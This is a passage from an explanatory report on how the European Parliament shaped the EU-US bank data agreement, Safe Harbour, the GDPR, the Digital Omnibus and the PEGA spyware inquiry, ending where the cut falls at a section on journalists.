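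Finextra's *MEPs nod through Swift data sharing deal* reported that MEPs also secured a promise that the EU would start work on its own system for extracting the data, which would end the need to send it to the United States in bulk. The Council invited the Commission to present a framework for the system within a year. If no such system existed after five years, the EU would consider whether to renew the agreement.

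Claude Moraes, a British Socialist MEP, told the Associated Press in *EU parliament ratifies data sharing deal with US* (2010) that the text contained "the key protections we would expect to see". But EDRi argued in *SWIFT agreement adopted by the European Parliament* (2010) that MEPs had not kept to their own February position. That criticism was fair on bulk transfers, which the agreement allowed to continue. MEPs had also wanted to help choose the EU's overseer from a shortlist of three, but the text they approved gave that appointment to the Commission.

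### Whether Europol's check worked

Europol's check is the easiest of the new safeguards to assess, because a separate body, the Joint Supervisory Body, inspected it four times. The body consisted of experts from the member states' data protection authorities and had access to all of Europol's files. It normally kept its reports on individual inspections secret, but it published versions of its findings on the bank data because of the strong public interest and the lack of other information, according to the *Fifth Activity Report of the Joint Supervisory Body of Europol* (2013).

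At the first inspection, in November 2010, the supervisors found the American requests too general and abstract for anyone to judge whether the data were necessary, yet Europol had approved every one. US officials had given some of the reasons orally, which made a proper audit impossible. Alexander Alvaro, the German MEP in charge of the file, said that Europol seemed to be "rubberstamping" the requests. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, wanted the EU to terminate the agreement.

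Europol (2011) defended itself in a note to MEPs that April. It had received eight requests in eight months and approved them all, but it had asked for more written information on five. Agreed procedures gave it 48 hours to check a request, but it took longer in six cases, and once took 16 days. The requests and their supporting documents averaged 56 pages. Europol accepted all five of the supervisors' recommendations, including one to ask for more of the American reasoning in writing.

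The same note shows how little the check could achieve even when Europol did it carefully. A typical request covered four weeks and listed countries and categories of data, not suspects. A new one arrived each month, so the transfers were almost continuous. Europol never saw the data that SWIFT sent and could not say how much there was. Its staff saw the necessity of the data as a matter for police judgement, while the supervisors thought it also involved data protection. Europol had to consult the Treasury before rejecting a request. It also needed written American permission to share the Treasury's information with anyone else, so MEPs could not verify its checks.

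Europol also had an interest in the answer because it receives leads from the programme. The European Citizen (2012), a blog on EU affairs, described it as "not exactly the impartial check of a judicial body". Europol's interest grew as it received more leads. US officials volunteered eight in 2013 and 904 in 2014, and Europol's own search requests brought in another 4,414 in 2014, according to the Europol Joint Supervisory Body's *Europol JSB Inspection of the Implementation of the TFTP Agreement* (2015).

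The procedure improved. By the third inspection, in November 2012, the supervisors found the requests clearer and more accurate, and in 2015 they judged Europol's procedures sufficient. But they also repeated that "a massive, regular, data transfer" was taking place, and that this was inherent in the programme. Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement* quotes an earlier passage in which they called the transfer of huge data sets, mostly about people under no suspicion, a political question for legislators. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2019) later found that Europol handled the checks well overall, but noted that it relied on the Treasury's word that the Treasury had assessed which countries and message types it needed, and had not seen the assessment.

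There is less evidence about the other safeguards. The Joint Supervisory Body could inspect Europol but not the Treasury, so most of what the public knows about the overseers comes from joint reviews by the Commission and the Treasury, which had negotiated the agreement. EDRi's *Implementation of the SWIFT agreement under review* reported that the EU side of the first review, which included data protection officials, concluded in 2011 that both parties had put all the relevant parts of the agreement into practice. It reached that conclusion within weeks of the Joint Supervisory Body's first, damning report on Europol.

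On the whole, the Parliament's refusal of consent led to a check that made the Treasury explain itself better over the years. It did not noticeably reduce the amount of data leaving Europe, which had been the larger worry. MEPs could do little about this after July 2010, because the agreement needed their consent only once. It ran for five years and has since renewed automatically each year unless one side objects, with no further vote in the Parliament.

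### The request to suspend, 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), began to release secret documents about the agency's mass surveillance of phone and internet traffic. Press reports based on the documents later suggested that the NSA was accessing SWIFT's data directly, outside the agreement. The disclosures also strengthened the case for the stricter EU data protection law that the Commission had already proposed.

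Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner for home affairs, wrote to the US Treasury in July, and in September she asked for the formal consultations that the agreement provides for. On 9 October she told MEPs that the Commission had no evidence of illegal access and would not call for suspension, according to Agence Europe's *Commission will not call for TFTP suspension* (2013). On 23 October MEPs nevertheless adopted a resolution asking for suspension, by 280 votes to 254 with 30 abstentions. They also asked for Europol's cybercrime centre to carry out an on-site technical investigation into whether anyone had broken into SWIFT's servers. They acknowledged that they had no formal power to suspend an agreement, but argued that the Commission would have to act if the Parliament withdrew its support, according to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the suspension of the TFTP agreement* (2013).

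The Commission did not accept that argument. Malmström (2013), in *Statement By Commissioner Malmström On The European Parliament's Resolution*, replied the same day that the agreement would remain in place while she waited for written assurances from Washington. She closed the consultations on 27 November. According to Agence Europe's *US avoids reprisals on NSA but mixed feelings at EP* (2013), she had found no proof of a breach and said the EU did not suspend agreements "on the basis of press articles alone". She also argued that the programme worked. Investigators had used it after the Boston Marathon bombing that April and to trace Europeans who trained as terrorists in Syria. Over three years, 158 requests from EU countries had produced 924 leads.

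Malmström's first reason depended on an inquiry that consisted largely of questions to the Americans, though she also had information from SWIFT. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch Liberal MEP, said that the Commission had investigated "and concluded that everything is hunky dory", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *EU backs down on its threat to suspend data-sharing agreements with US*. No member state had asked for the technical investigation that might have settled the matter, so proof was lacking partly because nobody had looked for it, much as with defeat devices in diesel cars. The EU did not need proof to end the agreement. A party can suspend it only if the other has broken it, but either can terminate it at six months' notice without giving a reason.

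Still, there was a reasonable case against suspension. If the NSA was breaking into SWIFT's network, stopping the official transfers would not have kept it out. Suspension would have worked only as a sanction, and European police would have lost the leads they got from the data. The Commission also could not have suspended the agreement alone, since under Article 218 of the TFEU the Council decides on a proposal from the Commission. The member states' governments, whose own intelligence services worked with the NSA, had shown no wish to suspend it.

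MEPs had warned that they would remember the Commission's response when they voted on future agreements. In 't Veld had made a similar threat about a planned agreement on airline passenger data in 2011, after the first inspection of Europol. But the Parliament approved that agreement, which took effect in July 2012, so the Commission had some reason to doubt that MEPs would carry out their threat.

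### The surveillance inquiry and the end of Safe Harbour

The Parliament had meanwhile told its civil liberties committee to investigate mass surveillance. The inquiry lasted six months and, because a standing committee ran it, lacked the formal status of the BSE and diesel committees. Moraes drafted its report. On 12 March 2014 MEPs adopted the resulting resolution by 544 votes to 78, with 60 abstentions, a far larger majority than in October. They repeated the call to suspend the bank data agreement and warned that mass surveillance could endanger their consent to a planned EU-US trade deal, according to the Parliament's press release, *US NSA*. The trade talks stalled in 2016 without producing an agreement, so MEPs never had the chance to withhold consent.

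They also demanded the suspension of Safe Harbour. EU law allows companies to send personal data to a country outside the EU if the Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. In 2000 the Commission made such a decision for American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and thousands of others signed up. Because Safe Harbour rested on a Commission decision and not on a treaty, the Commission could suspend or revoke it without asking the United States and without the formal Council vote needed to suspend the bank data agreement.

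The Commission chose to negotiate. In November 2013 it had already criticised how Safe Harbour worked and sent the US authorities 13 recommendations, on matters such as transparency, complaints procedures and American officials' access to the data. It promised to report on progress by summer 2014. The Commission had a commercial reason for caution that even some of its critics shared. Hannes Swoboda, who led the Socialists, thought Safe Harbour unsafe but said that suspending it could harm European companies.

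The Court of Justice ended Safe Harbour on 6 October 2015, nearly 19 months after the Parliament's call, by declaring the Commission's decision of 2000 invalid. The case began with Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian who complained to the Irish data protection authority in June 2013 about Facebook sending his data to the United States. He complained before MEPs had started their inquiry, so the case did not depend on it. The judges' evidence included the Commission's own findings of 2013 about American access to the data. The Commission had left Safe Harbour in force for almost two years after making those findings. It adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, which the Court struck down in 2020.

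On 29 October 2015, MEPs passed a resolution by 342 votes to 274. They said that the ruling confirmed what the Parliament had long argued, and complained that the Commission had disregarded their call to suspend the bank data agreement. They had never received the promised report on the 13 recommendations, according to Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's files (*Resolution on the follow-up to the European Parliament resolution*, 2015). They gave the Commission until December to act, and reserved the right to sue it for failure to act or to hold back part of its budget.

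### One programme, two votes

In 2010 MEPs refused consent to the agreement and got a new one with additional safeguards in under six months. When they asked for its suspension in 2013, the Commission kept the position it had announced two weeks before the vote. The main reason for the difference is probably that the 2010 vote was binding and the 2013 vote was not, but several other things had also changed.

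The most important difference was that by 2013 inaction favoured the Treasury. In early 2010 SWIFT had just moved European messages out of American reach, so the Treasury could get them only under an agreement approved by the Parliament, and the Americans had to come back with a better offer. By 2013 the agreement was in force, and the data would keep flowing unless those who wanted a change persuaded both the Commission and the Council. Even with a formal vote on suspension, MEPs might have struggled, because their majority had shrunk from 182 votes to 26.

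What MEPs asked for in 2013 was also harder to grant than what they had asked for in 2010. In 2010 the Commission could satisfy them by negotiating better terms, which the United States was willing to discuss. In 2013 it would have had to accuse an ally of breaking an agreement, on evidence it regarded as unproven, and give up a programme that European police had come to use.

Safe Harbour helps test these explanations, because the Commission did not need another party's signature to suspend it and had itself found serious faults. MEPs called for suspension by a majority of almost seven to one, but the Commission still preferred to negotiate. This suggests that Parliament's lack of a binding vote also mattered a good deal in 2013, though commercial interests weighed against suspension too. A court eventually struck down Safe Harbour after a complaint from a single citizen.

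## The General Data Protection Regulation

On 12 March 2014, MEPs called for an end to Safe Harbour and voted on a new data protection law. The second vote set the Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council. The resulting law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is stricter than the Commission's proposal in several respects.

The GDPR governs how companies, public bodies and other organisations use information about identifiable people. Organisations need a legal ground to use this information, such as the person's consent. People can see what an organisation holds about them, correct it and in many cases have it deleted. National data protection authorities enforce the rules and can impose fines. The Commission began the reform itself, although the Parliament often gets the credit for pushing it into this law.

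### A reform already under way

The EU's first general data protection law was a 1995 directive, adopted before most Europeans used the internet. A directive sets a goal and leaves each member state to write its own law to meet it, so companies faced different rules, and regulators with different powers, in each country. In 2007 the Commission still concluded that the directive needed no amendment, according to Bloomberg Law's *The European Commission's Proposed Data Protection Regulation* (2012).

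The European Commission launched a review only two years later, with a conference in May 2009 and a public consultation from July to December that drew 168 responses. Its *A comprehensive approach on personal data protection in the European Union* (2010), published that November, set out its planned changes. A second consultation on those plans drew 305 responses. MEPs adopted their resolution on the plans on 6 July 2011, and the Commission proposed the regulation on 25 January 2012.

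Since 2007, social networks had gained hundreds of millions of members. Multinational companies were complaining about the patchwork of national laws. The Lisbon Treaty, in force from December 2009, gave the EU an explicit power to legislate on data protection, including in police work. The European Council, in which the national leaders meet, had invited the Commission to evaluate the existing rules. MEPs had also welcomed the idea of a comprehensive scheme in a resolution of November 2009, but the Commission had begun its consultation four months earlier.

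### What MEPs asked for in 2011 and what they got

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, drafted the 2011 resolution. It welcomes the Commission's plans and makes some 50 points, most of them general. The table compares the most concrete requests in the European Parliament's *Report on a comprehensive approach on personal data protection* (2011) with what the Commission had planned the previous November and what it later proposed.

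| MEPs' request, July 2011 | Commission's plans, November 2010 | Commission's proposal, January 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| A "right to be forgotten", meaning a right to have data deleted | To clarify this right | Included |
| Data portability, meaning a right to move one's data to another service | To create this right | Included |
| Notification of data breaches in every sector, not only telecoms | To examine how to extend the duty | Included |
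| Consent valid only if explicit | To clarify and strengthen the rules | Included |
| Mandatory data protection officers, with care for small firms | Under consideration | Included for public bodies, larger companies and those that monitor people |
| Mandatory privacy impact assessments | Under consideration for some cases | Included for risky uses of data |
| Severe sanctions, including criminal ones | To consider stronger sanctions, including criminal ones | Fines of up to 2 percent of turnover; criminal penalties left to member states |
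| Rules on profiling, with a definition of the term | No definition planned | Rules included, but no definition |
| Collective claims for compensation | To consider letting associations go to court | Associations could sue on people's behalf, but not for compensation |
| The same rules for the EU's own institutions | To adapt their separate rules later | Institutions left out |

Nearly everything the Commission granted MEPs was already in its own plans. It did not adopt their further requests on the definition of profiling, collective compensation and the EU's institutions. It also put the rules for police in a separate directive, although MEPs had wanted the general rules to cover police work.

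The timing also left MEPs little room to change much. The Commission's internal board for impact assessments gave its opinion on the draft assessment on 9 September 2011, two months after the vote. EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)11* (2012), the Commission's own account, says the resolution "supported the Commission's approach". In Greens/EFA's *EP demands harmonised and strong data protection law* (2011), Jan Philipp Albrecht, the German Green who had wanted to end the bank data agreement, similarly said that the Parliament had "thrown its weight behind" the efforts of the justice commissioner, Viviane Reding.

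MEPs can more plausibly take credit for the duty to report data breaches. In 2009 they were negotiating changes to the EU's telecoms laws, which require phone and internet companies to report breaches, and wanted the duty to cover online services too. The Commission declared that it took note of the Parliament's will and would prepare proposals, as appropriate, by the end of 2011. It quoted this declaration in its 2010 plans, and the proposal came less than a month after the deadline. The Commission might have extended the duty anyway, since banks and online shops also lose data, but it made its dated promise to MEPs before the consultation. MEPs obtained that promise while they had a vote on a law the Commission wanted, and they had no such vote in July 2011.

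### Four thousand amendments

The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and hoped for agreement by the end of 2012. Governments were less keen, and at an informal meeting in Nicosia in July 2012, ministers discussed the costs for business, the treatment of public bodies and the many details that the Commission could later fill in by itself. A Council of the EU paper from late that year also recorded a preference for a directive, which would have left more to national laws.

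The Parliament's civil liberties committee made Albrecht its rapporteur. His draft report of January 2013 contained 350 amendments, most of them meant to strengthen the proposal. Other MEPs and committees brought the total to nearly 4,000. Albrecht and the shadow rapporteurs, who followed the bill for the other political groups, spent months merging these into compromises that most groups could accept. The committee had planned to vote in the spring but did not approve the text until 21 October 2013, with one vote against.

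The full Parliament approved the text on 12 March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, with 22 abstentions. The separate directive on police data, which Albrecht did not draft, passed that day by only 371 votes to 276, so MEPs were far from united on data protection in general. They voted before the elections that May so that the new Parliament could continue work on the file from a formal first-reading position.

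The Council was still divided and did not agree its position until June 2015, 15 months after the Parliament. The negotiators reached a deal that December. Both institutions adopted the regulation in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018, nine years after the conference that opened the review.

MEPs used their amendments to pursue requests that the Commission had not taken up in 2012. The final law defines profiling, as they had asked in 2011. It also lets associations claim compensation on people's behalf, but only where national law allows it. A separate regulation in 2018 set equivalent rules for the EU's institutions. Both MEPs and the Commission had wanted all consent to be explicit, but the final law requires this only in certain cases, such as for health data. Otherwise consent must be "unambiguous", the Council's wording.

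### Two provisions from draft to law

In November 2011 the Commission's justice department circulated a draft of the regulation to the other departments, and the draft leaked. It shows that the Commission weakened or dropped provisions before publishing its proposal, two of which the Parliament later brought back.

| Stage | Highest fine | Demands for data by foreign authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, November 2011 | 5 percent of worldwide annual turnover | Not enforceable without an international agreement; companies need a regulator's permission to comply |
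| Commission's proposal, January 2012 | 2 percent, or €1 million for bodies that are not companies | No article |
| Parliament's position, March 2014 | 5 percent or €100 million, whichever is higher | Restored, with a duty to tell the people concerned |
| Council's position, June 2015 | 2 percent, or €1 million for bodies that are not companies | No article |
| Final law, April 2016 | 4 percent or €20 million, whichever is higher | Not enforceable without an international agreement; no need for a regulator's permission |

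#### Fines

Under the 1995 directive each member state set its own penalties, and many were trivial for a large company. In January 2014 the French authority fined Google €150,000, the largest fine it had ever imposed. The Commission's proposal tied fines to worldwide turnover, as EU competition law already did. Voss's resolution had called for "severe and dissuasive sanctions" without suggesting a figure or a link to turnover.

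For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would have been €200 million under the Commission's proposal and €500 million under the Parliament's text. The final law set it at €400 million, two-thirds of the way from the Commission's figure to the Parliament's. The fixed sum matters more for small firms. A company with a turnover of €20 million would have risked at most €400,000 under the proposal, but the final law allows a fine of up to €20 million, its whole turnover, although the authorities must keep fines proportionate.

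In the regulation's first seven years no authority fined a very large company anywhere near the ceiling. The biggest fine was the €1.2 billion that the Irish authority imposed on Meta, Facebook's owner, in May 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States. That was roughly 1 percent of Meta's turnover in the previous year, so even the Commission's 2 percent ceiling would have permitted it. But the ceiling also affects fines well below it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advises them to start their calculation from a share of the legal maximum, which is at least 20 percent for the gravest infringements. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the calculation for such an infringement therefore starts at €80 million or more, compared with €40 million under the Commission's ceiling.

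#### Demands by foreign authorities

A court or agency outside the EU may order a company to hand over data on people in Europe, forcing it to break either the foreign law or the European one. Under the leaked draft, such an order would have had no force in the EU unless it rested on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, which lets one country's authorities ask another's for evidence. The company would also have had to tell its data protection authority about the demand and get permission before complying.

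The US Department of Commerce circulated a note criticising the draft in December 2011, and the article was missing from the proposal a month later. In June 2013, after the first Snowden disclosures, the Financial Times reported that the Commission had dropped the article following lobbying by senior American officials. The sequence fits that account, though other Commission departments had their own objections to the draft.

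Albrecht had already restored the article in his report of January 2013, five months before Snowden's disclosures. The Parliament's final text also required companies to tell people when an authority had demanded their data. The Council's text did not include the article, but MEPs got it into the law as Article 48.

The provision they got, Article 48, is weaker than it looks. It does not require companies to tell anyone about a foreign demand for data or to ask permission. It also leaves intact the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, so a company may comply with a foreign order if it can rely on one of them, such as an important public interest recognised by EU or national law. The Commission relied on the article in a December 2017 brief to the US Supreme Court about emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, arguing that a foreign court's order does not in itself make a transfer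 lawful. In March 2018 the US Congress ended that case by passing the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the companies store it.

Article 48 would also do little against the surveillance that Snowden revealed. American intelligence orders usually forbid companies to disclose them, so European authorities would rarely learn of a breach, and agencies can tap cables without any company's cooperation.

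The Commission's own justice department had drafted both the 5 percent fine and the article on foreign demands, but could not get them through the Commission. The Parliament revived both ideas and pressed for them until the governments gave way.

### Lobbyists and the Snowden disclosures

American technology companies, banks, advertisers and trade associations lobbied MEPs heavily over the regulation. In February 2013 activists and journalists launched LobbyPlag, a website that compared MEPs' amendments with lobbyists' position papers. It found passages that MEPs had copied word for word from papers by Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and others. The copying shows how little time MEPs and their small staffs had to write technical law themselves. It does not show that only industry influenced the amendments, since privacy groups also sent in drafts, or that lobbyists won, since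 tabling an amendment is easy and most of the 4,000 failed.

Some political scientists think Snowden's disclosures changed the outcome. Agustín Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, argues that business opposition was on course to weaken the reform until the disclosures made privacy a public cause. Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman (2019), in *The MNC-Coalition Paradox*, argue that large companies lost despite their resources because public attention made the prominence of foreign firms in the opposing coalition a liability.

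The timing gives this some support. Two other committees had called for softer rules in early 2013. In October, after four months of headlines about Snowden's disclosures, MEPs who had tabled industry's amendments voted for Albrecht's compromises. The committee approved the 5 percent ceiling on fines in that vote, so the disclosures may have helped raise it. They had less influence on the article on foreign demands, which Albrecht had already proposed, but they made it much harder to vote against.

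The disclosures had less effect on governments. The national leaders met on 24 October 2013, three days after the committee's vote and a day after Germany announced that American agencies might have tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. But they called only for "timely" adoption and mentioned 2015, so the law would not pass before the elections. The Council kept the 2 percent ceiling in its position of June 2015. If Snowden saved the regulation, he did so mostly by uniting the Parliament, which approved its text almost unanimously before two more years of negotiation.

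### The proposals to loosen the regulation

The Commission is now trying to cut back the GDPR. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Two days earlier, the Council had approved a more modest reform to speed up complaints that involve several countries, as Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises streamlining of GDPR rules for data transfers between countries* (2025) reported. The Commission opened its call for evidence on the omnibus on 16 September, nine weeks before the proposal, whereas it began consulting on the GDPR in 2009, two and a half years before proposing it.

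The most disputed change concerns the definition of personal data. Companies often pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key separately. The GDPR generally still protects such data because someone can link them back to a person. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition so that data would not always count as personal just because somebody could use them to identify an individual. A company that received coded data without the key could then more easily use them outside the regulation, for instance to train AI systems.

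The data protection authorities opposed this in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, said that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Governments had also opposed it since February, and by March they had dropped it from their first compromise, along with other changes that EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), counted among the most dangerous. EDRi still wanted the EU to reject the whole bill.

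The Council of the EU settled its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation, with guidance from the European Data Protection Board. But it would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Companies could do so on the ground of "legitimate interest", without consent and even without replacing names. The GDPR already allows organisations to use data on this ground if their interests outweigh those of the people concerned, who can object. Rudl calls this legal basis shaky in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org. The Council would also allow some use of sensitive data, such as health records, in developing and running AI systems. It added safeguards to the Commission's version of this exception, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data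 rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had wanted the Commission to assess the effects of the changes in advance, but not all of its objections favoured more privacy. It had also joined France in resisting a plan to let people refuse tracking once, in their browser, instead of on every website. The Council rejected that plan and will instead propose more cases in which websites need no consent for cookies, the small files that sites store on people's devices.

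The Parliament has been slower. Its negotiators presented a first draft on 13 July 2026 that would change several parts of the Commission's proposal (Tar 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). By October MEPs had tabled over 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. noyb, the privacy group that Maximillian Schrems founded, scored MEPs in its *Ranking* (2026) on whether their amendments would protect people or companies. In a debate on 22 October, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, criticised the easing of rules for AI training (Soares 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Voss, who drafted the 2011 resolution, had come to think by 2021 that the GDPR needed a rewrite, partly because of AI.

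MEPs are due to settle their position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. In 2014 the Parliament had a nearly unanimous text ready 15 months before the governments did. This time the governments have moved first, and they have rejected the change that MEPs would have found easiest to unite against. National leaders have also urged both institutions to keep up the pace of simplification. MEPs can still insist on stricter rules for AI training if a majority of them want to.

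## Pegasus and other spyware

The GDPR does not cover national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each member state. In 2021 journalists revealed that governments, some of them in the EU, had hacked the phones of reporters and politicians. When European governments had to explain themselves, they usually cited national security. MEPs held a 15-month inquiry and asked the Commission for EU rules on spyware, but by October 2026 it had not proposed a law in response.

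### How Pegasus works

Pegasus is spyware that NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells to governments. *Setting spyware standards after the Pegasus scandal* (Mildebrath, 2024), a briefing by the Parliament's research service, describes how Pegasus breaks into a mobile phone and copies messages, passwords, locations and data from installed apps. The operator can also listen to calls and switch on the microphone and camera. Encrypted messaging apps offer little protection, because Pegasus reads messages on the phone itself, where they appear in plain text.

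Pegasus can infect a phone without the owner opening a link or answering a call. *Espionage Against the European Parliament*, a report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reconstructs an attack on an iPhone in October 2022. The attacker sent specially crafted data to the phone's software for controlling household devices, then malicious content to the component that screens incoming messages. Pegasus was using the phone's mobile data within two minutes of the first recorded contact.

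Such attacks exploit flaws the manufacturer has not yet fixed, so spyware companies have a reason to keep the flaws secret, and every other phone of the same kind stays vulnerable. In 2024 Google's researchers found Russian state hackers using attacks "identical or strikingly similar" to those of NSO Group and Intellexa, another spyware company, according to *Despite Spyware Attacks on Its Own Officials, EU Response Falls Short* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026).

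### The cases in four countries

In July 2021, 80 journalists from 17 news organisations published the Pegasus Project. They worked from a leaked list of more than 50,000 potential targets (Lostri 2023, *PEGA Committee Votes on Spyware Recommendations*). The list included over 180 journalists in 20 countries, among them Hungary, Spain and France (EDRi, *Will the Brussels spyware scandal finally convince the EU to act?*). Only a forensic examination could show whether a listed person's phone had been hacked. In Hungary, Amnesty International found Pegasus on the phones of two reporters at Direkt36, an investigative news site (EDRi, *Brussels rocked by major spyware scandal*).

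The scandals in Poland, Spain and Greece broke over the following year, largely because of Citizen Lab's work. In Poland the targets included Krzysztof Brejza, who had run the opposition's parliamentary campaign in 2019. Brejza, now an MEP, told the Parliament in 2025 that the attackers had taken 90,000 messages in six months and that state television had broadcast falsified versions.

In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported attacks on dozens of people connected with the Catalan independence movement in Spain, including three MEPs. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, was also a target. MEPs later saw "strong indications" that the governments of Morocco and Rwanda had spied on prominent EU citizens, including heads of state, according to the European Parliament press release *Spyware*.

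The Greek scandal concerned Intellexa's spyware, Predator. In March 2022 Citizen Lab confirmed that someone had used it against Thanasis Koukakis, an investigative journalist. That summer the Parliament's technicians found that someone had tried to install it on the phone of Nikos Androulakis, an MEP who led one of Greece's opposition parties.

### An inquiry with little cooperation

MEPs voted on 10 March 2022 to set up a 38-member committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, into breaches of EU law and maladministration in the use of "Pegasus and equivalent surveillance spyware". Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch Christian Democrat, chaired it, and Sophie in 't Veld, who had pressed the Commission over the bank data agreement, drafted its report. It started work on 19 April, a day after the Catalan revelations, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament committee of inquiry into Pegasus spyware starts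 work*. The members visited Israel, Poland, Greece, Cyprus, Hungary and Spain, and by Lenaers's count they spoke to more than 200 people.

Like the earlier committees of inquiry, PEGA could invite witnesses but not compel them. This limit mattered more for PEGA because intelligence services held most of the evidence. The Polish government declined to meet the delegation that visited Warsaw. In late 2022, In 't Veld said that the authorities and the spyware industry had "largely refused to cooperate", according to a transcript in *Die EU muss handeln und Staatstrojaner kontrollieren*. The full Parliament later made the same complaint about the governments, the Council and the Commission. The committee therefore relied heavily on journalists, forensic researchers and the targets themselves.

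It also had trouble agreeing on what to say about governments led by its members' own parties. In 't Veld's draft drew more than 2,100 amendments. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s PEGA Committee of Inquiry calls on Member States*, some observers expected before the vote that the centre-right would abstain on Greece and the Socialists on Spain, each to protect a sister party in government. EDRi complained in *PEGA Committee does not go all the way on spyware regulation* (2023) that amendments shifted blame to countries outside the EU and removed blunt criticism of governments within it.

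On 8 May 2023 the committee adopted its findings by 30 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions, and its recommendations by 30 to 5, with 2 abstentions. It found that the governments of Poland and Hungary had dismantled independent oversight and used spyware to monitor the opposition, critics and the press. It judged that spyware was used occasionally in Greece for "political and financial gains", but not as part of a wider authoritarian plan. It considered Spain's courts independent and its safeguards sufficient, but wanted a full investigation of 47 cases in which it was unclear who had authorised the spying. It also found that Cyprus had become a hub for exporting spyware.

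### What MEPs asked for in June 2023

On 15 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted the recommendations by 411 votes to 97, with 37 abstentions. In 't Veld's draft had demanded an immediate moratorium, but the final version let governments continue using spyware if, by the end of the year, they investigated past abuse, brought their laws into line with European case law, committed to involving Europol, and repealed export licences that broke EU rules. The Commission was to assess by 30 November whether the five countries had done so. EDRi pointed out that the text set no penalty for missing the deadline and left unclear whether governments had to stop using spyware in the meantime.

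MEPs also wanted a permanent EU law on how police forces use spyware. A judge would have to approve each operation in advance, and police could use spyware only to investigate crimes on a closed list. They would have to tell targets afterwards and delete irrelevant data. The software would carry a marker so that oversight bodies could tell which authority had used it. Mildebrath notes that these standards go further than the minimum European courts have required.

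MEPs based the proposed law on the EU's powers over criminal justice because the EU has no general power over national security. But governments had mostly used spyware under their intelligence laws, and they could avoid the new standards by calling an operation a matter of national security. MEPs therefore also asked for a common legal definition of national security as a ground for surveillance. Agence Europe reported that the committee had replaced a call for a European definition with a weaker call to "delimit" the concept.

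MEPs also wanted companies to sell spyware only to public authorities, and only if it was designed to meet the standards. Companies could not run the hacking for their customers as a service. MEPs wanted the Commission to examine how member states had licensed spyware exports, and they proposed joint EU-US lists of approved and banned suppliers, according to the European Parliament's *Recommendation to the Council and the Commission* (2023). They also proposed an EU Tech Lab, independent of governments, to check people's phones free of charge and produce forensic evidence for courts. They told the Commission to investigate suspected attacks on its own officials and to present a plan by 1 August to enforce existing laws properly.

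The recommendation asked the Commission to propose laws "promptly", but MEPs did not make it a formal request under Article 225. The 411 votes in favour would have been enough for one, which needed 353, a majority of all members at the time. Von der Leyen had promised in 2019 to answer such requests with a legislative act. Without one, the Commission only had to give MEPs a written account of what it had done.

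### A response that kept receding

The Commission missed even the mid-September 2023 deadline for that account. On 17 October Věra Jourová, the vice-president for values and transparency, told MEPs that it intended to issue guidelines rather than propose a law, according to Agence Europe's *Spyware in EU, MEPs criticise Commission’s decision to rely on non-legislative tools*. On 22 November Didier Reynders, the justice commissioner, condemned illegal access to people's data. The Commission was still "clarifying the boundaries" between EU law and national security, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission accused of not doing enough to tackle spyware abuse*.

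The next day MEPs adopted a resolution deploring the lack of legislative follow-up, by 425 votes to 108, with 23 abstentions. Five groups from the centre-right to the far left had tabled it. According to the European Parliament's *Resolution on the lack of legislative follow-up by the Commission* (2023), the Commission had still not replied formally more than five months after the recommendation. MEPs asked for a plan "without undue delay" and repeated their request for an assessment of the five countries, which was due a week later. They again chose an ordinary resolution, so the European Commission's formal reply, *Suite donnée à la résolution non législative du Parlement européen* (2024), treats the text as non-legislative.

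The guidelines became a planned "communication", a policy statement without legal force. By November 2024 a draft had leaked to POLITICO. Under the draft, governments could not use their responsibility for national security "in a way that undermines the effectiveness of EU law" on privacy, according to heise online's *EU Commission*. The Commission also had in mind minimum safeguards that would apply whatever the purpose of the surveillance. These would have partly closed the gap in MEPs' own proposal, though only as advice.

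The communication had still not appeared when MEPs debated spyware on 16 June 2025, two years after their recommendation. According to the European Parliament's record of the debate, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green, asked what had happened to it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, listed existing laws on data protection, media freedom and software security and agreed that "further work is needed", but did not answer the question. Lenaers, who belongs to the same political family as von der Leyen, said that the Commission had promised little and still managed to "overpromise and under deliver".

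### The clause on journalists

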